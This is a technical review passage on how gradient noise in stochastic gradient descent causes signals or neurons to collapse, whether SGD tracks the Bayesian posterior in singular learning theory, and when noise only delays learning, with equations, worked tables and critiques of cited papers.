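A network with many neurons can lose some signals and learn others. Chen and colleagues study a two-layer linear network, the student, which computes W₂W₁x. Its targets come from a teacher, a fixed linear map of low rank, with random errors added. A singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and targets into signals, each linking one input direction to one output direction. The singular value s is the signal's strength. Some signals come mainly from the teacher, and others only from the errors.

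The analysis needs four assumptions. The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the student's initial weights line up with the signals, its two layers start out balanced, and the label noise acts on each signal separately. The student then learns each signal independently. If θ is the weight that each layer gives to a signal, the student reproduces the signal with strength θ², and

dθ = (sθ − θ³) dt + √η ζ θ dW.

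This is the double-well equation with s in place of μ and √η ζ in place of ζ, so any signal weaker than ηζ²/2 collapses to zero, however long training lasts.

Signals stronger than ηζ²/2 survive, but the student learns them at reduced strength. The logarithm of θ drifts at the rate s − θ² − ηζ²/2, and this drift must average zero in the long run, so the learned strength θ² averages s − ηζ²/2. If ηζ²/2 is 0.1, the student learns signals of 0.05, 0.3 and 1 with average strengths of 0, 0.2 and 0.9.

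### After a drop in the learning rate

Lowering the learning rate lowers the threshold, so the origin starts to repel some of the signals that had collapsed. How soon the student learns them depends on how close to zero they came. While θ is small, each step changes its logarithm by an average of

η(s − ηζ²/2).

The table shows what happens for ζ = 1 when the learning rate falls from 0.2 to 0.02, which lowers the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01.

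| Signal | Average change in log θ over 1,000 steps at η = 0.2 | Steps at η = 0.02 to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | −19 | Never |
| 0.02 | −16 | 80,000 |
| 0.05 | −10 | 12,500 |
| 0.08 | −4 | 2,900 |

Another 1,000 steps at the high learning rate would double both the fall and the time needed to undo it. The weakest signals fall furthest and recover most slowly. They keep falling even after the training loss has stopped changing, because a signal already close to zero contributes almost nothing to the loss.

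By contrast, the learned strength of a strong signal, one of size 1, never came near zero, and its average rises from 0.9 to 0.99 within about 100 steps of the drop. For a long time after the drop, the student therefore reproduces the strong signals almost in full and the weak ones hardly at all.

This lowers the test error if the weak signals are mostly noise. Chen and colleagues use random matrix theory to describe when this happens. In a large problem with as many outputs as inputs, and in suitable units, errors in the targets alone create signals with strengths between 0 and 2. A teacher signal weaker than 1 is lost among them because no direction in the data lines up with it. Fitting all the signals between 0 and 2 only adds error to the student's predictions.

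Chen and colleagues tested this with 64 inputs, 64 outputs and a teacher with only eight signals, so that most of the 64 signals in the data came from errors. They trained students for 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 3, then for another 10,000 at 0.3. Students with more label noise had lower test error. In a variant without label noise, smaller batches also lowered test error. However, if the teacher had many weak signals and the targets had few errors, the same mechanism would discard real information.

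### More inputs and more neurons

The single neuron has one input, and the teacher-student model assumes that the signals do not interact. Noise in several directions at once can have the opposite effect. Suppose that the noise has size ζr in each of k directions leading away from an invariant set, where r is the distance from it. Noise directly toward or away from the set lowers the average logarithm of r at the rate ζ²/2, as in one dimension. Noise in a sideways direction always increases the distance, by Pythagoras's theorem, and raises the average logarithm at the rate ζ²/2. With k − 1 sideways directions, the total is

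(k − 2)ζ²/2.

The noise pulls inward for k = 1, has no net effect for k = 2 and pushes outward for k = 3 or more. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) gives a corresponding condition and concludes that with more directions, the average gradient or weight decay must supply the inward pull. The same dependence on k holds for the incoming weights of a single linear neuron with k uncorrelated inputs, so the simple threshold for one input does not apply to a neuron with hundreds of them.

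Other neurons can reverse the effect again. In *SGD vs GD*, Varre, Sagitova and Flammarion (2024) study two-layer linear networks with ordinary label noise, which does not act on each signal separately. They criticize the noise assumption of Chen and colleagues because it hides a force that drives the singular values of the weights apart. With k inputs, k neurons and one output, noise changes the logarithm of the smallest squared singular value through three terms, measured here in the same unit. Noise in the k input directions contributes +k, repulsion from the other k − 1 singular values contributes −(k − 1) or less, and the Itô term contributes −2. The total is at most −1, so the noise pulls the smallest singular value toward zero however many inputs there are.

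Varre and colleagues also prove that, when the hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs and outputs combined, label noise makes a certain determinant of the weights shrink exponentially at a fixed rate, from any starting point. Without noise, training leaves this determinant unchanged. A vanishing determinant implies that at least one singular value approaches zero, but not how many do. They leave the complete behavior of the singular values as an open problem. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) likewise describes the dynamics of stochastic collapse as poorly understood, including when a network collapses and to which simpler structure.

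### Neurons that become identical

For identical neurons, Chen and colleagues report simulations but no threshold. In a network with two hidden neurons trained with label noise, the neurons' weights became equal. Higher learning rates and stronger noise sped this up, but past a certain point the neurons no longer merged.

In *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about two nearly identical neurons. They train two ReLU neurons on one task and then on another. The first task needs only one neuron, and together with weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, it turns the two neurons toward the same direction. The second task rewards neurons that point in opposite directions. Its loss is at least 0.59 if the neurons have the same direction, but can fall below 0.27 if they separate.

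The average gradient on the second task pushes the neurons apart, but this push comes entirely from inputs that activate only one of them. If the angle between the neurons is δ, a random input does this with probability δ/π. On all other inputs, both neurons receive the same kind of update, and on average weight decay brings them closer together. To separate the neurons, SGD therefore has to draw an input that activates only one of them before the angle shrinks further. With a batch size of 16, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.05, the expected number of such inputs that SGD will ever draw is less than one once δ falls below about 0.00001 radians.

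In a simulation with these settings, full gradient descent separated the neurons after about 34,000 steps, while four SGD runs never drew a distinguishing input and stayed at a loss of about 0.6. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the first phase lasts longer than a multiple of log(B/η), SGD will probably stay trapped for a time that grows exponentially with 1/η. Unlike stochastic collapse, this trap does not need a large learning rate, but the first phase must be long. For any fixed length of that phase, SGD with small enough steps separates the neurons.

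### Type-II saddles

Most points where a neuron is dead or duplicated are not minima, because the network could lower its loss by using the neuron. Ziyin and colleagues divide these saddles into two types by their gradient noise. If a ReLU neuron's outgoing weight is zero but its incoming weights are not, individual examples can still push the outgoing weight up or down even when the average gradient is zero. This is a Type-I saddle, and its noise starts the escape at once. If the incoming weights are also zero, no example changes the neuron's weights, and the saddle is Type-II. When Ziyin and colleagues started a ReLU network near each type of saddle, all runs began to leave the Type-I saddle immediately but left the Type-II saddle only after a long delay.

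At a Type-II saddle, the noise only has to vanish along directions where the average loss has zero or negative curvature, so the rest of the network can keep fluctuating while one neuron stays dead.

Ziyin and colleagues consider networks that have no output bias and whose activation function passes through the origin and is approximately linear there. They prove that the point where all weights and biases are zero is either a minimum or a Type-II saddle. Networks usually start with small random weights, so they begin training near such a saddle. But the saddle does not always attract SGD. With three or more layers, the gradient near this point involves products of at least two small weights, and the noise vanishes too quickly to change what gradient descent would do there.

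Ziyin and colleagues work out four possible outcomes of SGD for a two-layer network with one neuron and one input. The noise comes from sampling examples, with no label noise added. Near the origin, an example's loss is −xy w₁w₂ plus a constant, so a step with learning rate η multiplies w₁ + w₂ by 1 + ηxy and w₁ − w₂ by 1 − ηxy. Suppose xy is 1 or −0.9 with equal probability, which gives an average signal of 0.05. The two weights need the same sign to fit this signal, so their sum has to grow and their difference has to shrink.

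| Learning rate | w₁ + w₂ | w₁ − w₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.111 | Grows | Shrinks | SGD learns the signal |
| 0.111 to 1.44 | Shrinks | Shrinks | SGD collapses onto the saddle |
| 1.44 to 1.55 | Shrinks | Grows | SGD learns the wrong sign |
| Above 1.55 | Grows | Grows | Both combinations are unstable |

The first boundary is close to the threshold of 0.1 for the same signal with label noise of size 1, because the random variation in xy has a similar size, 0.95. The table applies only near the origin, where the linear approximation is valid. For normally distributed data, the phase with the wrong sign seemed to disappear as the data set grew, but the collapse did not.

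### A saddle that predicts better than a minimum

Ziyin and colleagues also tested what happens when SGD starts at a minimum but the learning rate is too high for it to stay there. Their network had one hidden neuron with the swish activation, z/(1 + e^(−z)). They generated 100 examples from y = 0.1 swish(x) + 0.9ε, where x and ε are standard normal, so the targets were mostly noise. The loss has two minima, A and B, and a saddle C at the origin, where the network always outputs zero. The largest curvature is about 7.7 at A and 3.0 at B.

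As the learning rate rose, SGD moved to the saddle C from either the sharp minimum A or the flatter minimum B. It diverged only at still higher learning rates. The Lyapunov exponent predicted both the move and the learning rate at which it occurred. A common theory, which judges stability by the variance of the parameters, instead predicts that SGD will leave A for B and then diverge when B becomes unstable too.

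The training loss is higher at C than at either minimum, because each minimum has the best outgoing weight for its incoming weight, and setting that outgoing weight to zero would give the same output as C. But on new data, C predicted much better than B and only slightly worse than A.

The slopes at x = 0 help explain this. The true function has a slope of 0.05 there, while the slope is about 0.07 at A, about −0.17 at B and zero at C. B has fitted the noise so closely that its slope has the wrong sign. C's slope is closer to the true one than B's, but not as close as A's. A higher learning rate therefore improves the predictions of a run that starts at B and slightly worsens those of a run that starts at A, although it raises the training loss of both.

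## The view that SGD favors the same degenerate regions as the Bayesian posterior

In most of the collapse cases, gradient noise is strong but vanishes at certain parameters. If the noise were uniform, as in Langevin dynamics, SGD would instead favor degenerate minima, like the posterior, because more low-loss volume surrounds them.

The volume law gives the strength of this preference. A minimum with loss L and learning coefficient λ has a weight of roughly e^(−L/T) T^λ, where the temperature T replaces 1/n. If two minima have the same loss and learning coefficients of 1/2 and 1/4, the more degenerate one is T^(−1/4) times as likely, which is ten times at T = 0.0001.

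Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei argued in 2017 that SGD approximately samples from a posterior near a minimum. But as *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) explains, this result requires constant, uniform noise and a nondegenerate minimum. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the functions that networks learn rather than their parameters. They found that the probability of SGD learning a function correlates strongly with the function's posterior probability, with smaller differences that depend on settings such as batch size.

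### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to extend the correspondence to degenerate minima. They start by observing that late in training, a network's weights often drift from their starting point more slowly than a particle in Brownian motion would. Water moves through soil in a similar way, because dead ends and narrow channels slow it. In their model, low-loss parameters are the pores of the soil and high-loss parameters are the solid matter.

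The walk dimension d_w describes how slowly SGD moves. After time t, its distance from the start is proportional to t^(1/d_w), so d_w is 2 for Brownian motion and higher for slower movement. The spectral dimension d_s describes how much new territory SGD covers, with the visited volume growing like t^(d_s/2). If the low-loss volume within a distance R grows like R^λ, the visited volume must also grow like t^(λ/d_w). Equating the two exponents gives

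d_w = 2λ/d_s.

To find where SGD ends up, Hennick and De Baerdemacker use a version of the Fokker–Planck equation whose time derivative includes a memory of past movement. In a steady state the density no longer changes, so the memory term drops out. If the noise has a single diffusion coefficient D within a region, the density there is

p(w) ∝ e^(−γL(w)/D),

where γ is the strength of the gradient's pull. With γ = 1, raising this density to the power nD and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior. D therefore acts as a temperature, and depends on how easily SGD can move through the region:

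D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

The length ξ is the scale over which the model averages out small details of the loss. For ξ = 0.5 and d_s = 20, D is 1 where λ = 20 and 2 where λ = 30. D is higher where λ is lower only if ξ is above 1. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe D as higher where λ is lower, but they use ξ = 0.5 in their main experiment.

The steady-state formula applies only where λ is roughly constant, so it does not compare regions with different λ. A separate theorem comes closer to such a comparison by giving the time SGD takes to pass through a region. This time is proportional to ε^λ, the volume of parameters with loss below ε, divided by D and by a measure of how easy the region is to leave. If two regions have the same D and are equally easy to leave, then at ε = 0.0001 SGD spends ten times as long in a region with λ = 1/4 as in one with λ = 1/2.

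The relation between d_w and λ gives the wrong d_w even for the simple loss w₁² with two parameters, which has a straight, flat valley and λ = 1/2. Uniform noise moves the parameters along the valley in ordinary Brownian motion, so d_w = 2 and d_s = 1, but the formula gives d_w = 1, which would mean movement at a constant speed. The mismatch arises because λ is half the number of directions across the valley, while the walk depends on the number of directions along it.

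### What the experiments measured

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the model on small language models that had already learned to write simple stories, training each for another 1,000 steps. They also fine-tuned image classifiers, including ResNet-18. The table lists their estimates for four networks. The last column shows how much the distance would grow if training continued for 1,000 times as long.

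| Network | λ | d_s | d_w | Growth in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 3.0 | 10-fold |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 3.2 | 9-fold |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 2.0 | 30-fold |
| ResNet-18 | 72.1 | 0.57 | 253 | 1.03-fold |

Brownian motion would give 32-fold growth, so TinyStories-33M was close to Brownian motion and ResNet-18 hardly moved. A power law explained at least 98% of the variation in distance in each network.

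This is weaker support for the theory than it seems. Hennick and De Baerdemacker did not measure d_s separately, but calculated it by multiplying the slope of log distance against log time by 2λ. Substituting this d_s into the formula for d_w cancels λ, so a good fit confirms the power law but does not test whether λ determines its exponent. λ also cancels out of their prediction that d_s is at most λ, which is equivalent to the slope being at most ½, or SGD moving no faster than Brownian motion.

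In another experiment, they trained 50 identical networks to classify handwritten digits, each from a different random start. The final estimates of λ were all between 18.4 and 23.8, but d_s ranged from slightly below zero to 15.5, so differences in λ were too small to explain why some runs moved so much more than others. However, across their digit classifiers, they report a strong correlation between the average λ and the total distance when batches were large and learning rates low. That result does not depend on the diffusion model.

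Their most direct comparison with the posterior used a small classification problem with 512 examples. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons from 500 random starting points, discarded the runs that had not converged, and grouped the remaining solutions into clusters. The solutions were concentrated at low values of λ. They then estimated the posterior weight of each cluster with a Langevin dynamics sampler. SGD's distribution was skewed toward one cluster and did not match the sampler's. After tempering, the two nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009, where zero means identical.

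Two choices made agreement more likely. Hennick and De Baerdemacker selected the values of ξ that brought the theoretical and observed distributions closest together. They also started the sampler from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest λ, because their theory concerns the local posterior. The result supports a correspondence near the regions SGD reaches, but the sampler was unlikely to find good regions that SGD had missed.

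### How Langevin noise finds degenerate minima

A commenter in the online discussion *My impression of singular learning theory* raised a more basic objection. Singular points may dominate the posterior because they have the most volume around them, but the commenter saw no mechanism that would attract SGD to them. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Martin Larsson derives such a mechanism for uniform noise.

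Larsson's main example is the loss

V(x₁, x₂) = x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are positive integers. The loss is zero on both axes. Around a point on the x₁-axis away from the origin, it rises like x₂^(2k₂), so λ = 1/(2k₂). On the x₂-axis, λ = 1/(2k₁) for the same reason.

Suppose that Langevin dynamics with a low temperature T starts on the x₁-axis. Noise keeps pushing x₂ away from zero and the gradient keeps bringing it back. This happens much faster than x₁ changes, so x₂ settles into a density proportional to e^(−V/T) with x₁ held fixed. Under this density the average of V is T/(2k₂), whatever the value of x₁. The slope of V in the x₁ direction is 2k₁V/x₁, and replacing V by its average gives

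dx₁ ≈ −(k₁/k₂)(T/x₁) dt + √(2T) dW.

The loss is flat along the axis, but x₁ still drifts toward the origin, and the drift grows without limit as x₁ approaches zero. It drifts because the strip of low loss around the axis widens toward the origin, in proportion to |x₁|^(−k₁/k₂), and random motion is more likely to lead into the wider part.

The equation describes a Bessel process, which always reaches the origin for these values of k₁ and k₂. What happens next depends on which is larger:

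- If k₁ > k₂, the x₂-axis has the lower λ. The origin absorbs the motion along the x₁-axis, which then continues along the x₂-axis. There the pull toward the origin is only (k₂/k₁)T/x₂, too weak to hold x₂ at zero. In the limit of low temperature, the process stays on the x₂-axis forever.
- If k₁ = k₂, both axes have the same λ, but the origin has multiplicity 2. The process stops there.
- If k₁ < k₂, it is already on the axis with the lower λ and remains there, passing through the origin from time to time.

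For x₁⁴x₂², the process moves from an axis with λ = 1/2 to one with λ = 1/4. The average of x₁² falls at a rate of 2T, so starting from x₁ = 1, the process takes time 1/(2T) on average to reach the origin. If T and the learning rate are both 0.01, this is about 5,000 steps, whereas moving downhill typically takes on the order of 100 steps.

Absorption is complete only in the limit of zero temperature. At any positive temperature the process can return to the x₁-axis, and its long-run probabilities reflect how often it does. On the square [−1, 1]², considering only the parts of the axes more than ½ from the origin, the region around the x₂-axis has about six times as much probability as the region around the x₁-axis at T = 0.0001. The ratio is 60 at T = 10⁻⁸.

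Larsson's theorem extends this picture to any nonnegative real-analytic loss that reaches zero. It divides the minimizers into strata, sets of points with the same λ and m. It then considers an integral that determines the Langevin process,

∫ |∇f(x)|² e^(−V(x)/T) dx,

in which f is a test function. Larsson proves that on each stratum, for suitable test functions and after rescaling, these integrals converge to ones that describe random motion within the stratum. This motion can leave its stratum only at the edge, and inside the region under study, the points at the edge belong to strata that are more degenerate. The process should therefore pass through ever more degenerate strata until it reaches the most degenerate one accessible from its starting point.

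Earlier proofs by Li and colleagues (2022) covered only smooth valleys with positive curvature in every direction across them. Larsson's theorem also covers crossings and other singular points. However, Larsson does not prove that runs of Langevin dynamics converge to the limiting motion, and uses only a heuristic argument to join the motions on different strata.

### Assumptions that fail in the collapse cases

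Larsson's theorem requires a real-analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks but not the double well or the single neuron with a square activation. These two examples still fall outside the theorem because their noise is not uniform and they collapse at points that are not minima. Larsson mentions noise whose covariance equals the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, as an important case that the method does not yet handle.

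The single neuron f(x) = w₂(w₁x)² shows how Langevin noise and SGD noise differ. Near the dead neurons with negative w₂, the loss is about 2.5 + |w₂|w₁², and Larsson's averaging argument gives a pull of T/(2|w₂|) toward w₂ = 0, where the low-loss region is wider. Langevin noise would thus carry w₂ to zero and eventually past it, where the neuron can recover. SGD cannot do this because the line w₁ = 0 is an invariant set on which its noise vanishes and neither weight moves.

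Hennick and De Baerdemacker assume batches large enough that noise does not dominate training, a small learning rate, and an approximate steady state. They note that label noise could prevent a steady state by driving a continual flow of probability. Their theorem on passage times also requires a Hessian with no negative eigenvalues, which excludes the maximum of the double well and ordinary saddles. The single neuron's origin meets this requirement because all second derivatives vanish there, but it has no learning coefficient and its noise is not uniform.

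Their argument for a single diffusion coefficient is also weak. They take the noise covariance to be proportional to the Hessian and prove that it gets arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity matrix when the learning rate is low enough or the batch large enough. But this is because the noise itself goes to zero, while the ratio between the noise in different directions stays the same.

The ratio matters even in a quadratic bowl with curvatures 1 and 0.01. The posterior variance is 100 times larger in the flatter direction because the loss rises more slowly there. But if the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, it is 100 times smaller in that direction. These effects cancel, so SGD spreads equally far in both directions no matter how weak the noise is, and no single temperature makes SGD's density match the posterior.

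Other arguments for the correspondence make similar assumptions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats SGD as sampling from a tempered posterior, provided that the gradient covariance varies slowly with the parameters. The covariance varies quickly near the maximum of the double well, rising a hundredfold between θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.1. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) adds that the sampling interpretation relies on Gaussian noise, although several studies have found gradient noise with heavier tails.

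Uneven noise can lead SGD toward the same regions that the posterior favors. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes how stronger noise in sharp minima pushes SGD out, so that it settles in flatter regions. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that, in a model with one sharp and one flat valley, SGD's noise produces a stronger preference for the flat valley than uniform noise would. In cases like these, SGD and the posterior both favor flatter regions, even though SGD is not sampling from the posterior.

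The noise also differs in strength. Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared SGD with the posterior using a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, so η/B was about 0.00008. The single neuron collapsed when η/B was 0.1, about 1,300 times higher. At 0.001, the neuron learned, as the posterior view predicts. The collapses limit the conditions under which SGD can follow the posterior, but they do not contradict results that assume weak or uniform noise.

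### The open question in singular learning theory

Researchers in singular learning theory, the field that studies λ and its role in Bayesian learning, generally do not regard the link to SGD as settled. Levine calls it a "central open question" whether the theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. As a first step, Levine proposes studying deep linear networks, whose loss falls in stages as they pass from one saddle to the next. The task is to define a suitable replacement for λ at these saddles and prove or refute that it rises each time the loss falls.

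*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) similarly describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models but only "conjecturally related" to the stages of SGD training. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote *Patterning*, has listed the difference between the posterior and SGD among the questions to resolve before the theory can explain why large networks predict well. Liam Carroll, who wrote an introduction to the theory, says its relation to SGD is "certainly an open question".

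As the number of examples grows, the posterior can shift from a simple region to one with a lower loss and a higher λ, and SGD makes similar jumps during training. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) proposes and tests the Bayesian Antecedent Hypothesis, which states that whenever SGD moves from one region to another, the posterior also has a transition between the same two regions at some sample size. The hypothesis does not require the reverse, and in the experiments one of the posterior's transitions never occurred under SGD. The paper found likely Bayesian counterparts for all but two of the SGD transitions it considered, and the evidence for those two was inconclusive.

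This argument assumes that SGD's transitions lower the loss. In the swish network, a high learning rate moved SGD from a minimum to a saddle with a higher loss. The posterior has no corresponding transition at large n. So if the hypothesis is applied to SGD at every learning rate, this kind of collapse is an exception to it.

Researchers can use the theory without assuming that SGD samples from a posterior. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) studies a "local Bayesian model" around each trained parameter w*, with a Gaussian prior that keeps the sampler near w*. This measures the geometry around the point where SGD stopped, regardless of why it stopped there. But the measurement is hard to interpret after SGD collapses onto a saddle, because the sampler can find parameters nearby with lower loss. The standard estimate of λ is proportional to the average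 loss of the sampled parameters minus the loss at w*, so it can then become negative.

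## The view that noise delays learning without changing its end point

The third view is that, at ordinary learning rates, gradient noise mainly changes how long SGD takes, and that SGD ends where gradient descent on the full loss would have ended. The first two views hold that noise changes the end point. The oldest support for the third view comes from theorems about escape from saddles, which assume that the noise does not vanish at the saddles.

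### Theorems on escape from saddles

In 1990 Robin Pemantle proved that random processes in a broad class have zero probability of converging to an unstable equilibrium. SGD with a suitably shrinking learning rate belongs to this class if the noise near the equilibrium has at least some fixed strength in every direction. A saddle with a direction of negative curvature is an unstable equilibrium, so under these conditions SGD has zero probability of converging there.

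Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, added a time bound for small constant learning rates η. They assume that every critical point other than a minimum has a direction of negative curvature. Their algorithm adds a random vector of length one to each gradient. Near a saddle the gradient is close to zero, but the added vector moves the parameters slightly along the direction of negative curvature, and the curvature makes this displacement grow exponentially. The expected loss falls by order η within about 1/η steps, and the algorithm comes close to a local minimum with high probability within about 1/η² steps. These estimates omit logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the loss.

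Ge and colleagues note that SGD does not need the added vector if its own noise already has enough variance in every direction. Attali (2026) makes a similar assumption in a theorem about algorithms with constant steps and persistent noise. The theorem excludes strict local maxima and saddles from the limits of these algorithms' long-run distributions.

A hill with the loss −w²/2 shows why persistent noise matters. *Convergence, Sticking and Escape* works out this case for noise ξ that does not depend on w. Each step is

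w ← (1 + η)w + ηξ.

The hill magnifies earlier noise along with w itself. If ξ has variance one, the accumulated noise after t steps has a standard deviation of about √(η/2) e^(ηt). It reaches order one after about

(1/2η) log(1/η)

steps, which is 3,450 steps for η = 0.001 and 46,000 for η = 0.0001. SGD leaves after about this long even if it starts exactly at the maximum. On a flatter hill such as −w⁴, it stays for a time of order η^(−3/2), again apart from logarithms.

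If the noise vanishes at the maximum, the delay has no such limit. Gradient descent starting at a distance r from the top of the quadratic hill needs about (1/η) log(1/r) steps to leave, which grows without bound as r goes to zero. Noise proportional to the distance can also make r shrink. The theorems require both negative curvature and noise. The two-outcome model, with average loss aw²/4, has negative curvature at the maximum but no noise there. The dead neuron at w₁ = w₂ = 0 has neither, since the noise and all second derivatives of the loss are zero at that point.

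At high learning rates, added noise may not be enough to keep SGD away from a maximum of the loss. When Ziyin and colleagues added constant noise, SGD no longer settled at the maximum but could still favor it. Ge and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the learning rate to be below a limit that depends on the loss and the noise.

### The golden path

Experiments on larger networks in *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) supported the delay view. The researchers studied online learning, in which a network sees each training example only once. They trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on a synthetic data set of 5 million images and the language model GPT-2-small on web text, using several batch sizes. Larger batches consistently gave a lower loss after the same number of steps. When the networks instead made repeated passes over a smaller data set, large batches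 did better at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower test loss.

The advantage of large batches in online learning has two possible explanations. Noise might send SGD toward worse solutions, or it might only slow its progress toward the same solutions. Vyas and colleagues call the second possibility the golden path hypothesis. To test it, they trained one network with small batches, then switched to the large batch size used in a second run. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the second run's curve, with a delay for GPT-2-small but not for ResNet-18. After the switch, the two networks also computed similar functions.

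They also prove that in a quadratic bowl with uniform noise, the mean of SGD's parameters follows gradient descent exactly. This theorem does not help to decide between delay and collapse, because in the two-outcome model the mean also follows gradient descent even though typical runs go to the maximum.

The loss curves are also consistent with some collapse. In the teacher-student model, when noise drops, strong signals recover almost at once, while weak signals stay near zero for thousands of steps. On a loss curve, this could look like a sharp drop followed by delayed progress. The similarity of the functions is better evidence for a shared path than the loss curves are, although a wide network might lose a few neurons without changing its function much. Vyas and colleagues do not extend the hypothesis to the weights, where they say dead neurons and permutation symmetries make a simple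 version fail.

### One equation for each signal

Linear networks allow a more exact test. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Guillaume Corlouer and colleagues study student networks that start with small weights and learn a linear teacher from fresh examples. The inputs are uncorrelated and Gaussian, with variance one. As in the earlier teacher-student model, they assume that the weights line up with the signals and that the layers are balanced, so each signal evolves independently.

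Suppose that the teacher has a signal of strength s and that a two-layer student reproduces it with strength w. If the label noise has variance σ², then w follows

dw = [2w(s − w) + vw] dt + 2w√v dW,

v = (η/B)(2(s − w)² + σ²).

The term 2w(s − w) is the average effect of the gradient, and vw is a small correction due to the noise. With two layers, the published formula for this correction is nonzero at w = 0, but the correction in the exact one-input model is zero there. The version above uses the correct term, vw.

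When the labels are exact (σ = 0), the noise vanishes at both w = 0 and w = s and is strongest halfway between them. At low learning rates, SGD still leaves the saddle at w = 0 and settles at w = s, where the loss is lower. Vanishing noise is therefore not enough to make a saddle attractive.

While w is small, it grows roughly like e^(2st), where s is the signal's strength, so the student learns stronger signals first. For example, if w starts at 0.001 for each signal and η = 0.005, gradient descent takes about 690, 940 and 1,500 steps to bring w to half of s for signals of strength 1, 0.7 and 0.4. In the experiments by Corlouer and colleagues, SGD learned the signals in the same order as gradient descent but took longer. The delay was much larger than their stochastic differential equation predicted. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn every signal, while a simulation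 of the equation took about 30.

With exact labels, the long-run distribution has all its probability at w = s, where gradient descent also ends. With label noise and a small learning rate, Corlouer and colleagues find an approximately Gaussian distribution around s, with variance (η/B)σ²s for two layers. For s = 1, σ² = 0.1, η = 0.005 and batches of one, the standard deviation is about 0.02. The average of w is slightly below s, by about ησ²/(2B), in agreement with the teacher-student model. Corlouer and colleagues place the average slightly above s, but the point they give is where the average motion of w is zero.

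These results are compatible with collapse because the experiments used such weak noise. Near zero, the logarithm of w drifts at the rate 2s − (η/B)(2s² + σ²). It therefore falls if

(η/B)(s² + σ²/2) > s.

For weak signals the s² term is negligible, so the condition reduces to the teacher-student threshold. With a learning rate of 0.005, batches of one and σ² = 0.1, the threshold is a signal strength of 0.00025. The weakest signal in the standard experiments had a strength of 0.4, 1,600 times the threshold. In the networks with more than two layers, the noise also vanishes too quickly near zero to trap SGD there.

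### Collapse requires conflicting examples

Taken literally, the last condition predicts collapse even with exact labels, as long as ηs/B is greater than 1. A direct calculation, which Corlouer and colleagues do not make, shows that this prediction is wrong. Take a student with one input and two equal weights θ, so that its output is θ²x, and let the label be exactly y = sx with s > 0. One step of SGD on one example gives

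θ ← θ(1 + η(s − θ²)x²).

As long as θ² is below s, every example with a nonzero x makes θ larger. When θ is close to zero, each such example multiplies it by about 1 + ηsx², which is greater than 1. Averaging over a batch does not change this, so zero does not attract SGD at any learning rate or batch size.

The table compares the average change in log θ per step when θ is near zero with the change that the stochastic differential equation predicts. The inputs are Gaussian with variance one, and the batch size is one.

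| ηs | Continuous approximation | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.81 |

The approximation fails because it treats the variation in x² as Gaussian noise that can push θ up or down, whereas x² is never negative and no example can push θ toward zero. The error matters little in practice for this model because a learning rate that puts ηs above 1 is already too high. At such a rate, even gradient descent overshoots the solution θ² = s and cannot settle there.

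Label noise changes the result because it allows examples to conflict. Near zero, a step multiplies θ by 1 + ηxy. If an error flips the label's sign, xy is negative and the example pushes θ toward zero. Without such examples, the average logarithm of this factor cannot be negative, so collapse is impossible. The earlier cases of collapse also had conflicting examples, such as the bowl and the hill in the two-outcome model.

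In the one-input model, collapse requires conflict between examples, but conflict is often not enough. If 99 of 100 examples have xy = 1 and the other has xy = −1, collapse happens only when η is within about 10⁻³⁰ of 1. With several inputs, examples can conflict even when all the labels are exact, because a neuron's incoming weights may point partly away from the signal, so the calculation does not rule out collapse in larger networks with exact labels.

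### A trap that small steps do not remove

In all the collapse cases with a threshold, SGD can avoid the trap with a low enough learning rate from the start. This suggests the delay view might always be correct when the steps are small. The strongest recent objection is based on an example from Zhao and colleagues, in which two ReLU neurons become almost identical while learning one task and then have to separate to learn another.

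The inputs come from a disk of radius 2, and the loss is half the mean squared error. In the first task, the target is the input's first coordinate if it is positive and zero otherwise, which one neuron can compute. In the second task, the target is the input's distance from the center. Two neurons with the same direction act as a single neuron, so their loss on the second task cannot fall below 1 − 4/π², or about 0.59. If they point in opposite directions, each can cover half of the disk, and the loss can fall to 1 − 8/π², or about 0.19. With the weight decay used in the simulations, gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, ends at a loss of 0.194.

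Let κ be the strength of weight decay, and let τ be the length of the first task, measured in units of 1/η steps. During this task the angle δ between the neurons shrinks like e^(−κτ). On the second task, the average gradient makes the angle grow at the rate 2/π − κ. Gradient flow therefore needs a time of about

κτ/(2/π − κ)

to separate the neurons, plus a constant. For κ = 0.05 this is about 0.085τ, so training ten times as long on the first task makes recovery take roughly ten times as long.

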